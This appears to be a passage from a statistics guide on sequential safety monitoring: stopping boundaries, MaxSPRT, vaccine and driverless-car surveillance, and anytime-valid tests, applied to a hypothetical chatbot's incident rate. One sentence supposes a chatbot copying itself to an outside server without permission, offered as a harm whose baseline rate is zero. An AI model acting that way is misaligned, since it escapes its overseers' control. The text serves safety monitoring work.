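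To set the second boundary, the team considers each first count that would have let the chatbot continue, from 0 to 8. It multiplies the probability of that count by the probability that the next 2 million conversations bring enough incidents to reach the boundary. For example, after a first count of 8, reaching a boundary of 14 requires at least 6 more incidents. For a boundary of 14, these products add up to 2.4%, which brings the overall false-alarm probability to 4.5%. A boundary of 13 would raise it above 5%.

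O'Brien–Fleming-type spending allows a false-alarm probability of only 0.56% by the halfway point. The probability of ten or more incidents is 0.8%, which is too high, so the first boundary is 11. The second is again 14, and the overall false-alarm probability is 3.5%, well below 5% because incidents come in whole numbers.

| Boundaries | False-alarm probability | Power at the feared rate | Chance of stopping at the first look, at the feared rate | Expected incidents before monitoring ends, at the feared rate |
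|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 13 (unadjusted) | 9.0% | 83% | 55% | 11.6 |
| 9 and 14 (Pocock type) | 4.5% | 74% | 41% | 12.7 |
| 11 and 14 (O'Brien–Fleming type) | 3.5% | 73% | 18% | 14.5 |
| 14, second look only | 3.4% | 73% | – | 16.0 |

Lowering the false-alarm probability from 9.0% to 4.5% reduces the power from 83% to 74%. If the team considers 74% too low, it can collect more data. With looks after 3 million and 6 million conversations, Pocock-type spending gives boundaries of 12 and 19, a false-alarm probability of 4.7% and a power of 88%.

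These figures come directly from the Poisson distribution. Standard trial software often uses a normal approximation instead. Cook, Tiwari and colleagues (2011) warn in *Sequential Testing Working Group Report* that this approximation is unreliable when events are rare and checks are frequent. Their report was part of a pilot project for the FDA's system for monitoring marketed medical products.

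In the chatbot example, a 3.1% chance under the normal approximation corresponds to z = 1.87, or a count of 4 + 1.87 × 2 = 7.7, so the team would stop at 8 incidents. But the true probability of reaching 8 is 5.1%, so the first look alone would exceed the 5% allowed for the whole series.

### Looks at unplanned times

Suppose the chatbot is busier than expected, and the first look happens after 2.4 million conversations instead of 2 million. If the team kept its boundary of 9, the chance of a false alarm at that look would be 5.6%. With alpha spending, the team recalculates the boundary. The information fraction is now 0.6, which allows a 3.5% chance of a false alarm, so the boundary rises to 10. The second boundary stays at 14, and the overall false-alarm probability is 4.6%. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) gives a similar example,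 in which a look planned for the halfway point of a trial might happen at 53%.

A team can also look very early to protect against a disastrous release. DeMets and Lan suggest two looks before the halfway point, for example after 10% and 25% of the data. After 10%, or 400,000 conversations, the chatbot team expects 0.8 incidents at the baseline rate, and Pocock-type spending gives a boundary of 5 incidents. The chatbot would have only a 2% chance of reaching that boundary at the feared rate, but a 90% chance at ten times the baseline rate.

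*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* notes that this flexibility holds only if the timing of the looks does not depend on the results. DeMets and Lan were concerned about researchers who look more often as the results approach the boundary. Deliberate abuse of this sort can at worst double the false-alarm probability, though DeMets and Lan report that the effect is very small with the usual spending functions.

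In incident monitoring, the greater danger may be that a team postpones a check because the incident count is rising. Delay would not increase false alarms, but more people could be harmed before the team stops the product. The team can avoid both extra false alarms and delays by scheduling each check after a fixed amount of exposure and having the analysis run automatically.

### What a strict early boundary costs when the question is harm

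The two adjusted plans for the chatbot have almost the same power. But if the true rate is the feared 4 per million, the O'Brien–Fleming-type plan is less than half as likely as the other to stop at the first look, because its early boundary is stricter. The expected number of serious incidents before monitoring ends is therefore 14.5 under this plan, compared with 12.7 under the other. The stricter boundary also lowers the false-alarm probability from 4.5% to 3.5%. Which plan is better depends on how much harm an incident causes compared with an unnecessary stop.

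The difference is greatest for moderate problems. At three times the baseline rate, the Pocock-type plan has an 85% chance of stopping at the first look, compared with 65% for the other plan. At five times the baseline rate, both plans have a chance of about 99% or higher.

In a trial of a new treatment, a strict early boundary helps prevent stopping on unreliable results. The board of the beta-blocker trial wanted early results to be extreme before it considered stopping. At that stage there have been few events, the first patients may not resemble later ones, and random assignment may not yet have balanced the groups. Stopping too soon for benefit can put an ineffective drug into general use, whereas waiting for the next look delays a good drug by a few months. When the checks are for injuries caused by a product, waiting allows more people to be injured if the product is harmful.

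Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, explain that priorities change once a product is on the market. In a trial, statisticians care most about power and the number of patients, because recruiting patients is expensive. They usually care least about how long it takes to detect a problem, since a short delay affects only the participants.

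Most people who use a vaccine or drug after it goes on sale are outside the monitoring system, and detecting a problem weeks earlier may spare many of them harm. Extending the monitoring is cheap. Kulldorff and Silva therefore rank power first, time to detection second, and final sample size last.

The main argument against Pocock's shape, that it needs more data, is weaker when data arrive quickly. In the myeloma reanalysis, Pocock's shape required 28% more events, which could add a year or more to a trial with slow recruitment. A chatbot with a million conversations a day could increase a sample of 4 million by 28% in about one day.

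Safety researchers have largely reached the same conclusion. Cook and colleagues reported in 2011 that flat, Pocock-like boundaries were the most common in safety studies, while O'Brien-Fleming boundaries were common in studies of benefit. *Online Causal Inference with Application to Near Real-Time Post-Market Vaccine Safety Surveillance* (2021) describes the same division.

Some trials nevertheless apply the strict shape to harm. *The NICU Antibiotics and Outcomes (NANO) trial*, which compares antibiotics with a placebo in premature babies, uses O'Brien–Fleming boundaries for a combined measure of adverse outcomes. After a third of the babies have enrolled, the rule calls for a stop only if z exceeds 3.66 in either direction, a result with a probability below 0.025% if the two groups have the same risk. The monitoring board can still recommend stopping for other safety reasons. A developer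 that copied the boundary without such a board would lack this safeguard.

### One-sided and asymmetric boundaries

A two-sided 5% test allows a 2.5% false-alarm probability in each direction. A team that uses its boundaries in a one-sided plan like the chatbot's therefore has a 2.5% false-alarm probability for harm, and less power than boundaries set for a one-sided 5% test would give. For five looks, Lan and DeMets give a Pocock boundary of 2.12 for a one-sided 5% test, compared with 2.41 in the two-sided table. The one-sided O'Brien-Fleming boundary falls from 3.92 at the first look to 1.75 at the last.

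An asymmetric test has boundaries in both directions but requires different amounts of evidence to cross them. Lan and DeMets recommend one for trials against a placebo. Researchers in these trials want strong evidence before claiming that a new treatment works, but they have no interest in proving it harmful. A lower boundary also protects patients from toxicity during the trial.

PANDA illustrates this with a redesigned trial of a rapid heart test in emergency departments. At the first check, after 1,659 patients, the researchers would need a z value above 3.18 to claim that the test helps. If z were below 0.43, they could abandon the test for showing too little benefit, even if it did no harm.

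A developer that randomly assigns users to a new or old version could use the same design. It might require strong evidence before announcing that the new version is safer, but much weaker evidence of extra incidents before returning everyone to the old one. It should calculate the probabilities of wrongly keeping and wrongly withdrawing a version separately, since the two errors harm different people.

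### Binding and advisory boundaries

A team must also decide whether it has to stop when it reaches a boundary or can choose to continue. PANDA distinguishes binding rules, which a team must follow for the stated false-alarm probability to hold, from non-binding rules, which it can override without raising that probability.

DeMets and Lan point out that overruling a stop at a harm boundary makes false alarms less common, because fewer results lead to a stop. It also reduces protection. If the chatbot's managers always overruled a stop at the first look, they would in effect be following the last plan in the table, and the expected number of incidents at the feared rate would rise from 12.7 to 16.0.

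A second kind of boundary, which ends monitoring early because the results look good, can lead to more false alarms. If the team plans on stopping there, it can set a slightly lower harm boundary for the remaining looks and still keep the false-alarm probability at 5%. But if the results reach the second boundary and the team keeps monitoring, that probability will exceed 5%. It is safer to calculate the harm boundary as though monitoring will always continue.

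According to DeMets and Lan, a committee that overrules a stop can then treat the past boundaries as if they had been infinitely high. This makes the false-alarm probability already used available again for later looks. It would change nothing for the chatbot, because 14 is still the lowest count at the second look that keeps the total false-alarm probability below 5%. In a plan with more looks, it could lower the later boundaries.

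In trials, most boundaries are advisory. Ciolino and colleagues recommend that monitoring boards generally treat them as guidelines and consider them alongside everything else they know about the trial. Boards sometimes stop a trial for adverse events before it reaches any boundary, or continue one after it crosses a boundary because another outcome is trending unfavorably.

Some protocols set no numerical boundary for harm. *Efficacy of a needle-free blood collection device (PIVO Pro)* has an O'Brien–Fleming-type boundary for benefit, but leaves the monitoring board to judge whether the data suggest "unreasonable harm".

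An advisory boundary can be much more sensitive than a binding one. *Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins*, the protocol for a multiple sclerosis trial, sets a limit of 4% on the proportion of patients with serious adverse events. Investigators must consider whether to continue if they see 2 events among 13 to 27 patients, 3 among 28 to 44, and so on.

The protocol's counts come from a Bayesian method, which starts from an assumption about the event rate and updates it as data arrive. At each count, the probability that the true rate is above 4% is at least 90%. But if the true rate were exactly 4%, there would be a 29% chance of at least 2 events by the 27th patient. That false alarm rate would be far too high for an automatic stop, but it may be tolerable when an alarm leads to a review.

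The chatbot team could use both types. At the first look, 7 incidents could start an investigation while the product stays available, and 9 could trigger a rollback to the previous version. The chance of reaching 7 is 11% at the baseline rate and 69% at the feared rate. The investigation would often begin before the evidence was strong enough for a rollback, giving reviewers time to read the individual cases and look for a common cause.

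## When the harm is very rare

At the baseline rate, the chatbot team expects 4 incidents by its first look. Many serious harms are much rarer. If fatal crashes happen once per 100 million miles, a company that tests its cars for 10 million miles should expect only 0.1 of them. At such small counts, the usual approximations give the wrong boundaries, and even with the right boundary, a test may take years.

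### Exact boundaries for small counts

The normal approximation treats counts as symmetrically distributed around their mean. Counts of rare incidents are lopsided, because they cannot fall below zero but are occasionally several times higher than expected. For a single one-sided 5% test, the approximation puts the boundary 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, rounded up to the next whole incident.

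| Expected incidents | Approximate boundary | Its true false-alarm probability | Exact boundary | Its false-alarm probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 9.5% | 2 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 9.0% | 3 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 3 | 8.0% | 4 | 1.9% |
| 4 | 8 | 5.1% | 9 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 16 | 4.9% | 16 | 4.9% |

The two methods agree by the time 10 incidents are expected. When fewer than 1 is expected, the approximation allows nearly twice as many false alarms as intended. The error is much larger for strict early boundaries. The first of five O'Brien–Fleming looks has a one-sided boundary of z = 4.23, which should give a false alarm about once in 100,000 times. If 0.1 incidents are expected at that look, the approximation sets the boundary at 2 incidents, and the true probability of a false alarm is about 400 times higher than intended.

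The remedy is to use exact Poisson probabilities, as in the chatbot calculation. Kulldorff and Silva do this for all their boundaries and provide a free R package for it, *Sequential*. Even so, with 0.1 incidents expected, the team can choose only between a 9.5% and a 0.5% chance of a false alarm.

### The floor on detection

Suppose a team checks its product once, after enough use to expect 10 incidents at the baseline rate, and stops the product if 16 or more have occurred. This rule has a 4.9% chance of a false alarm and an 84% chance of detecting a doubled rate. The check comes after 5 million conversations for the chatbot, with its baseline of 2 incidents per million conversations, and after a billion miles for a car with a baseline of 1 death per 100 million miles. In both cases, if the rate has doubled, about 20 people have been harmed by the time of the check.

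A rarer harm takes longer to detect, but roughly the same number of people are harmed before the test detects it, because the test requires a certain number of incidents regardless of exposure. The chatbot reaches 5 million conversations in five days. If its baseline were 1 incident per 100 million conversations, the same test would take almost three years. A developer that replaces its model every few months would not finish the test on any version.

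The floor is lower for worse products. The table lists single tests with similar power. Its last column assumes that each incident harms one person.

| True rate, relative to baseline | Expected incidents at baseline | Boundary | False-alarm probability | Power | People harmed by the time of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 34.5 | 45 | 4.9% | 84% | 52 |
| 2 times | 10 | 16 | 4.9% | 84% | 20 |
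| 3 times | 3.2 | 7 | 4.5% | 84% | 10 |
| 5 times | 1.2 | 4 | 3.4% | 85% | 6 |
| 10 times | 0.35 | 2 | 4.9% | 86% | 3.5 |

If 20 injuries are too many, a team can reduce the number by accepting more false alarms. Suppose it checks when it expects 5 incidents and stops if it has seen at least 8. If the rate has doubled, 10 people will have been harmed by the time of the check, and the power is still 78%. The false-alarm probability rises to 13%. Checking more often also reduces the number of injuries, but not to one or two.

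### No incidents, or just one

Teams often have no incidents to analyze. If the true rate is *R*, the probability of seeing none over an exposure of *n* is e^(−*Rn*). This falls to 5% when *Rn* is about 3, so after *n* conversations without an incident, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The team would need 1.5 million incident-free conversations to be 95% confident that the chatbot's rate is below 2 per million.

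*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the car industry's use of the same calculation. In ISO 21448, a safety standard for driver assistance and automated driving, the distance a car must drive without a dangerous event is −ln(α) divided by the acceptable rate. The standard's example uses 67% confidence, which requires just over a third of the distance needed for 95%, but a car with exactly the acceptable rate would have a one-in-three chance of passing.

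The zero-incident test also fails many products that are safer than required. If the chatbot's incident rate is half the accepted rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 1.5 million conversations without an incident. At a tenth of the accepted rate, the chance is 74%. If an incident occurs, the team cannot simply extend the test, because the extra chance to pass would break the 95% guarantee.

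The opposite rule is to stop at the first incident. If the rule applies only to the chatbot's first 25,000 conversations, in which 0.05 incidents are expected at the baseline rate, the false-alarm probability is 4.9%. Its power is only 39% against a tenfold rate but exceeds 99% against a hundredfold one. If the team kept the rule for 500,000 conversations, an acceptable chatbot would have a 63% chance of triggering it.

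Kulldorff and Silva write that a signal at the first event may be appropriate in a phase 2 trial, a relatively small test of a new drug, but not once a product is on the market. Their objection is weak if the baseline rate is effectively zero. For example, no acceptable chatbot would copy itself to an outside server without permission, so a single confirmed case would show that something was wrong.

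### Wald's test

Abraham Wald published his sequential probability ratio test in 1945. It compares how well two specific rates explain the data so far and can be checked after every incident. Suppose the team expects *m* incidents at the baseline rate and observes *c*. If the true rate is *r* times the baseline, the mean is *rm*, and the ratio of the two Poisson probabilities is

[e^(−*rm*) (*rm*)^*c* / *c*!] ÷ [e^(−*m*) *m*^*c* / *c*!] = e^(−(*r* − 1)*m*) · *r*^*c*

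Taking the logarithm gives the test statistic:

*c* ln *r* − (*r* − 1)*m*

Each incident adds ln *r* to the statistic, and exposure without incidents steadily lowers it. The team stops the product when the statistic reaches ln[(1 − β)/α], where α is the false-alarm probability and β is the chance of missing a rate *r* times the baseline. If the statistic falls to ln[β/(1 − α)], the team accepts the baseline rate and ends the test.

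For the chatbot, *r* is 2. With α at 5% and β at 20%, the limits are 2.77 and −1.56. Each incident adds 0.69, and every 500,000 conversations subtract 1. After 2 million conversations, the team would stop the chatbot at 10 or more incidents, accept it at 3 or fewer, and otherwise keep watching. If the first 780,000 conversations passed without an incident, the team would accept the chatbot at that point.

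Suling and Pigeot (2012) write in *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* that this test is of limited use for an unknown risk because it requires the size of the increase in advance, as well as the baseline rate. The need to specify the increase in advance became a problem at the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collaboration between the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and several health plans that monitors vaccines through patients' electronic records.

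Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, recalls that the researchers tested a new childhood vaccine for both a 20% increase in risk and a doubling. The test for a doubling signaled an increase, while the test for a 20% increase indicated none. A run of early cases could produce this result, since each case adds almost four times as much to the statistic for a doubling as to the statistic for a 20% increase.

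Davis explains the problem using the reverse case, in which the true risk is 20% above the baseline. With *r* = 1.2, the test statistic tends to drift toward an alarm. With *r* = 2, it rises only if incidents exceed 1.44 times the expected number, so it tends to drift downward, and the researchers would probably declare the vaccine safe. The verdict therefore depends on the value of *r*, which the researchers had little basis for choosing.

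### MaxSPRT

Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician on the project, developed a version that estimates the increase from the data. It is the *maximized sequential probability ratio test*, or MaxSPRT. Wald's statistic is largest when *r* equals *c*/*m*, the ratio of observed to expected incidents. Substituting this value gives

*m* − *c* + *c* ln(*c*/*m*)

when *c* exceeds *m*, and zero otherwise. The team chooses a false-alarm probability and a maximum length for the monitoring, *T*, measured in expected baseline incidents. A computer then finds the critical value that an acceptable product has only a 5% chance of reaching at any point before *T*. There is no lower limit, so monitoring continues until the statistic reaches the critical value or the expected count reaches *T*.

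If the chatbot team sets *T* at 10, or 5 million conversations, the critical value is 3.47. By the end of monitoring, it takes 20 incidents to reach this value, compared with 16 in the single test. Being able to stop at any time therefore reduces the power to detect a doubling from 84% to 69%.

The early boundary, however, is very low. A single incident in the first 5,800 conversations would stop the chatbot. Kulldorff and Silva therefore examined tests that cannot raise an alarm until a minimum number of incidents has occurred. Some vaccine researchers already required two or three incidents but kept the original critical value, so their probability of a false alarm was lower than they had allowed for. Recalculating the critical value lets the test use the rest of that probability later in the monitoring. With a minimum of 3 incidents, the chatbot's critical value drops to 3.06, its final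 boundary falls from 20 to 19, and its power rises to 73%.

The next table applies their results to a longer plan for the chatbot, with *T* at 20, or 10 million conversations. The average times cover only the cases in which the test raises an alarm.

| Minimum incidents | Power against a doubling | Average conversations before an alarm, at twice the baseline | At four times the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
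| 1 | 92% | 3.5 million | 0.71 million |
| 3 | 94% | 3.3 million | 0.69 million |
| 6 | 95% | 3.3 million | 0.83 million |
| 10 | 96% | 3.5 million | 1.26 million |

A minimum of 3 is better than no minimum on every measure in the table. A minimum of 10 gives slightly more power but takes much longer to catch the worst products, which must harm at least 10 people before the team can act. Kulldorff and Silva suggest a minimum between 3 and 6. Monitoring must still begin with the first users, because the first few incidents could come at any time.

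With a minimum of 3, the longer plan also has more power than the single check after 5 million conversations, and at a doubled rate it raises the alarm after about 13 incidents on average instead of 20. This reduction depends on the team being willing to keep monitoring for up to 10 million conversations if the evidence remains unclear.

### When the baseline is wrong

Both tests treat the baseline as known, but the team often estimates it from earlier data, and a rare harm leaves few incidents to count. A baseline estimated from 16 incidents has a standard error of 25% of its value. Suppose the team believes the old version caused 2 incidents per million conversations, but the true figure was 2.5. A new version that is just as safe as the old one then has a 19% chance of reaching 16 incidents in 5 million conversations, instead of 4.9%.

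The conditional MaxSPRT, which Suling and Pigeot describe, allows for this uncertainty by treating the old and new counts as two samples. If there were *h* incidents over an old exposure of *A*, and *k* over a new exposure of *B*, the statistic is

*h* ln(*h*/*A*) + *k* ln(*k*/*B*) − (*h* + *k*) ln[(*h* + *k*)/(*A* + *B*)]

when the new rate is higher. Suppose the new chatbot has 16 incidents in 4 million conversations. Against a known baseline of 2 per million, the ordinary MaxSPRT statistic is 3.09, so a doubled rate explains the data about 22 times as well as the baseline does. If the baseline instead comes from 8 incidents in 4 million earlier conversations, the conditional statistic is only 1.36, a ratio of about 4. With 80 incidents in 40 million, it recovers to 2.74. The critical values also differ between the two tests, but the loss of evidence is clear.

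The conditional test corrects for chance errors in the baseline, but not for other differences between the old and new data, such as a change in the users or the classifier. With more data, such a difference is more likely to produce a wrong result. If the assumed baseline is 2 and the true one is 2.5, a new version that is as safe as the old one has about a 75% chance of failing a single test after 50 million conversations.

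*Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (Schuemie, Bu and colleagues, 2023) measured such errors using H1N1 flu vaccinations in the 2009–10 season. The researchers chose 93 outcomes that the vaccine could not plausibly cause, such as bruised toes and hepatitis C. Any apparent effect on these "negative controls" must come from chance or a flaw in the comparison. They compared the 28 days after vaccination with a similar period in the previous season, and checked the results monthly for nine months.

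| Method | False alarms among the negative controls |
|---|---|
| No correction | 28.0% |
| MaxSPRT only | 18.3% |
| Calibration only | 10.8% |
| Both | 5.4% |

Their calibration method fits a distribution to the errors in the negative controls. It then simulates many datasets in which the vaccine has no effect but the comparison has an error drawn from that distribution, and sets the critical value so that only 5% of them trigger an alarm. Calibration had a larger effect here than the correction for repeated checks. It assumes that the outcome of interest has the same kind of error as the controls, which Schuemie and colleagues admit is a leap of faith. In their simulations, it also often made the test miss more real harms.

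A better comparison made calibration almost unnecessary. When the researchers compared the 28 days after each person's vaccination with other periods in the same person's life, only 4.3% of controls raised a false alarm without calibration. A developer can get a similar benefit from a concurrent control group. If it must rely on past data, it could run the same classifier on users' opening messages, which the new version cannot have influenced. A jump in the share flagged would suggest that the users or the classifier had changed.

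### Vaccine surveillance

The Datalink first tried sequential testing by replaying old data week by week, as if the vaccines were new. One of them was RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine for infants that came on the market in late 1998. The manufacturer withdrew it the next year because it could cause intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel. By then, more than 500,000 infants had received it, according to Davis. Suling and Pigeot report that the replay detected the problem after 2,589 doses. This was an easy case, because the researchers knew which harm to look for and the risk was more than 20 times the normal one, but it showed that weekly data could have revealed the problem very early.

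Another replay at first gave the wrong result. It compared an old whooping cough vaccine with a newer one that had caused fewer reactions in trials, yet the old vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures. Davis attributes this to a rise in recorded seizures over the period, probably because the health plans had improved their data collection. Once the researchers controlled for this trend, the newer vaccine appeared safer.

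The Datalink made weekly monitoring routine in 2005. It soon found that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox caused about twice as many seizures as separate injections given together (a ratio of 1.98, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.43 to 2.73). The CDC then recommended separate injections for the first dose in young children unless the parents preferred the combination. Doctors had also reported a cluster of cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, among people given the meningitis vaccine Menactra. The weekly data contained no signal, which for so rare a disorder mainly rules out a large increase, and vaccination continued. Davis notes that a definitive answer would have needed a much larger study.

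In *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026) applied MaxSPRT to insurance records covering more than 43 million vaccinated people. They tested for heart attacks, myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle), anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) and, as a negative control, colonic diverticulitis (a bowel condition). The baseline for each age group was its rate in 2018 or 2019, whichever was lower. They replayed the data month by month, separately for each age group, type of vaccine and dose, and required at least two cases for a signal.

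The test found no signal for heart attacks or diverticulitis, but it found signals for the other two outcomes. The table gives some of the earliest signals.

| Outcome, vaccine type and age group | Date of signal | Cases after the first dose | Expected cases | Korean authorities recognized a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphylaxis, viral vector, 18–39 | April 30, 2021 | 9 | 0.01 | From the start of vaccination |
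| Myocarditis, mRNA, 18–39 | September 30, 2021 | 11 | 1.6 | March 14, 2022 |
| Myocarditis, protein-based, 40–64 | June 30, 2022 | 2 | 0.09 | December 29, 2022 |

The myocarditis signals came about five and a half months and six months before the authorities recognized the links. A live system might have lost much of that lead because Korean insurance claims can take three months, and sometimes more than six, to become available. Reports from other countries had also made Korean doctors more alert to myocarditis, which may have increased the number of diagnoses.

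For the protein-based vaccine, two cases were strong evidence because only 0.09 were expected. But the study relied on diagnostic codes without checking medical records, and with so few cases, a single wrong code would have removed the signal that month. Jeong and colleagues also made no correction for testing so many groups, and two of the anaphylaxis signals disappeared when they adjusted for seasonal changes. They treat the signals as reasons for further study, not proof of harm.

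In *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025) reviewed 18 such vaccine studies published between 2018 and mid-2024. The reviewers work for Pfizer, which sells vaccines. Eleven of the studies used a version of the probability ratio test, and 14 used past rates as a baseline. Only six followed up their signals with a more rigorous study. The shingles vaccine Shingrix shows why such follow-up is needed. Guillain–Barré syndrome increased fivefold early in the vaccine's rollout, but the increase did not last.

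The review found no use of these methods for medicines other than vaccines. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that vaccines suit them because exposure is brief, reactions usually soon follow, and many healthy people receive a new vaccine within a short time. A car crash or a dangerous chatbot reply has a similarly clear moment of exposure. A harm that builds up over months of conversations, such as emotional dependence, is closer to the slow side effects of a daily medicine. These tests also assume that past counts stay fixed, which *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* questions.

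### How many test miles are enough

Makers of driverless cars also face the floor on detection when they try to show that a rare harm is rare enough. A widely cited study from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, used the 2013 death rate for human drivers, 1.09 per 100 million miles, as its benchmark. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. Showing that it was 20% safer, with some deaths allowed, would take about 5 billion miles. Even then, a fleet that really was 20% safer would have no better than an even chance of passing this test.

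Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) object in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that this calculation ignores everything engineers know before the car reaches the road. They use a Bayesian method, which normally requires an initial probability for every possible death rate. With few or no deaths, the answer depends heavily on those initial probabilities. Their "conservative" version requires only a few beliefs that an assessor can defend, then uses the least favorable set of probabilities consistent with them.

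In the main example, the assessor is 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. The least favorable assumption about the other 10% is that the cars are only just worse than humans. The odds that the cars are safe enough therefore start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. That 2.1-fold increase takes 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs a 171-fold increase, which takes 476 million miles without a death.

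The reduction from RAND's 275 million miles comes entirely from the initial 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple backup system that can stop the car safely without machine learning, because engineers can verify such a system by established methods. That is a reasonable basis if the backup catches the main system's failures. A chatbot developer would find it harder to justify 90% confidence, because chatbot filters are often machine-learning models too.

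After one death, the conservative method requires a great deal of driving. To support a limit of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, the confident assessor needs 3.9 billion miles, while a Bayesian who starts with all rates equally likely needs 1.15 billion.

A software update can also require more test miles, depending on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain, the new version needs no further miles. With 99% confidence, it needs another 19 million, and with 80% confidence, another 170 million, which is more than the old version needed in the first place.

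Waymo has driven 271.3 million driverless miles, which shows that distances on RAND's scale are now achievable. But the company covered those miles over several years, with changing software, and mostly while carrying the public, so they could not serve as a test to pass before release.

For driver assistance, some engineers have proposed Wald's test as a way to reduce the distance driven in testing. Betschinske and colleagues examine a 2024 proposal that compares the acceptable failure rate with a worse one. This test needs fewer miles than the zero-event test, but it does not guarantee that a system slightly worse than acceptable will usually fail. That guarantee requires both rates in the comparison to be at or below the acceptable rate. They calculate that a test with the guarantee, evaluated at each failure and with a 1% chance of passing an unacceptable system, could require fewer miles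 than the zero-event test only if good systems failed the test about 92% of the time. Its advantage is that engineers do not have to start again after one failure.

### Counting precursors instead

The only way to get well below the floor is to count something more common than the harm. Suppose the chatbot has 50 near misses for every serious incident, which is 100 near misses per million conversations at the baseline rate. The team now expects 10 near misses after 100,000 conversations, and a boundary of 16 still has 84% power to detect a doubling. If near misses and serious incidents have both doubled, the expected number of serious incidents by then is 0.4 instead of 20.

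But an update could double the share of near misses that cause harm, from one in 50 to one in 25, without changing the number of near misses. Serious incidents would then double, but the near-miss test would have only a 4.9% chance of raising an alarm. To detect the change, the team would have to count about 20 serious incidents.

Betschinske and colleagues describe a more careful version for automatic emergency braking. A car brakes needlessly when it wrongly predicts a collision and acts on it. Engineers can measure how often false predictions occur, estimate what share trigger the brakes, and multiply the two to get the rate of needless braking. If each estimate has 97.5% confidence, the result has at least 95% confidence. The method reduces the test driving needed if false predictions are much more common than needless braking. However, estimating the share that trigger the brakes also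 requires data, and engineers who take that estimate from an older system must show that it still holds for the new one.

Another approach uses the severity of near misses as well as their number. Engineers record how close each encounter came to a collision, fit a curve to the most extreme cases and extend it to the point of impact. In studies that Betschinske and colleagues cite, this *extreme value analysis* gave crash rates consistent with traffic statistics and needed much less driving than a standard test. But the results depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness. They could use physical quantities such as distance and time to impact, whereas a chatbot developer would have to invent a scale for how close a reply came to causing harm.

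Precursors can also mislead when companies try to improve them. Driverless-car companies have reported "disengagements", in which control passes from the software to a human safety driver. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, warn that treating a falling disengagement rate as evidence of safety is wrong, and potentially dangerous because it gives companies a reason to improve that number instead of safety. As the software gets better, safety drivers may trust it more, pay less attention and fail to take over when they should. Disengagements would then fall partly because drivers were missing errors.

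A chatbot team that counts replies blocked by its filter has the same problem. Loosening the filter would produce fewer near misses while letting more dangerous replies through. The team can guard against this by counting near misses with a fixed version of the filter that runs in the background, even when the live one changes. The team also needs a second boundary on serious incidents, with its own share of the false-alarm probability, to catch harms that never appear as near misses.

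## Checking continuously while a release widens

Software teams watch their data by the minute and rarely know how long they will keep watching. A two-look plan gives them no valid test between looks. MaxSPRT allows a check after every incident, but the team must still fix a maximum length at the start. An *anytime-valid test* keeps its false-alarm guarantee however often the team checks and whenever it stops monitoring.

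### A bet against the baseline

The simplest version uses the same ratio as Wald's test but has no lower limit. With *c* incidents observed and *m* expected at the baseline rate, the ratio is

*r*^*c* · e^(−(*r* − 1)*m*)

The team stops the product when this measure of evidence against the baseline reaches 20.

The reason for using 20 is easier to see if we think of the ratio as money. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes an *e-value*, the general name for such a measure, as the winnings of a bettor who wagers against the null hypothesis. Suppose she starts with $1 and *r* is 2. Each incident doubles her money, and every 500,000 conversations divide it by e, or about 2.7. If the chatbot's true rate equals the baseline, the game is fair and her average wealth stays at exactly $1, because the average value of 2^*c* for a Poisson count *c* with mean *m* is e^*m*.

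Her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. If it were higher, she could quit as soon as she reached $20 and leave with more than 5% of $20, or more than $1, on average. Nobody can do that in a fair game without going into debt. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. It holds for any number of checks because the argument doesn't depend on when she looks at her money.

After 2 million conversations, the chatbot team expects 4 incidents at the baseline rate. Ten incidents would give a ratio of 18.8 and 11 would give 37.5, so the threshold is 11. After 4 million conversations, the threshold is 16. Both thresholds are two incidents higher than those in the Pocock-type plan with two looks.

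| | Two planned looks | Anytime-valid test, *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold after 2 million conversations | 9 | 11 |
| Threshold after 4 million conversations | 14 | 16 |
| False-alarm probability | 4.5% over 4 million conversations | 4.0% over any length of time |
| Chance of stopping within 4 million conversations, at the feared rate | 74% | 62% |
| Average incidents before a stop, at ten times the baseline | 40 | 5 or 6 |

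The higher thresholds somewhat reduce the test's power over the first 4 million conversations, but they let the team keep going without recalculating anything if the evidence is unclear. At the feared rate, the test is certain to stop the chatbot eventually, on average after 4.2 million conversations and 17 incidents. The team can also call an extra meeting because the numbers look bad, which would have been a problem with alpha spending.

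Continuous checking helps most when a release's incident rate is far above the baseline. At ten times the baseline rate, the two-look plan would not allow a stop until 2 million conversations, after about 40 incidents. The anytime-valid test allows a stop after 5 incidents if they occur within the first 235,000 conversations.

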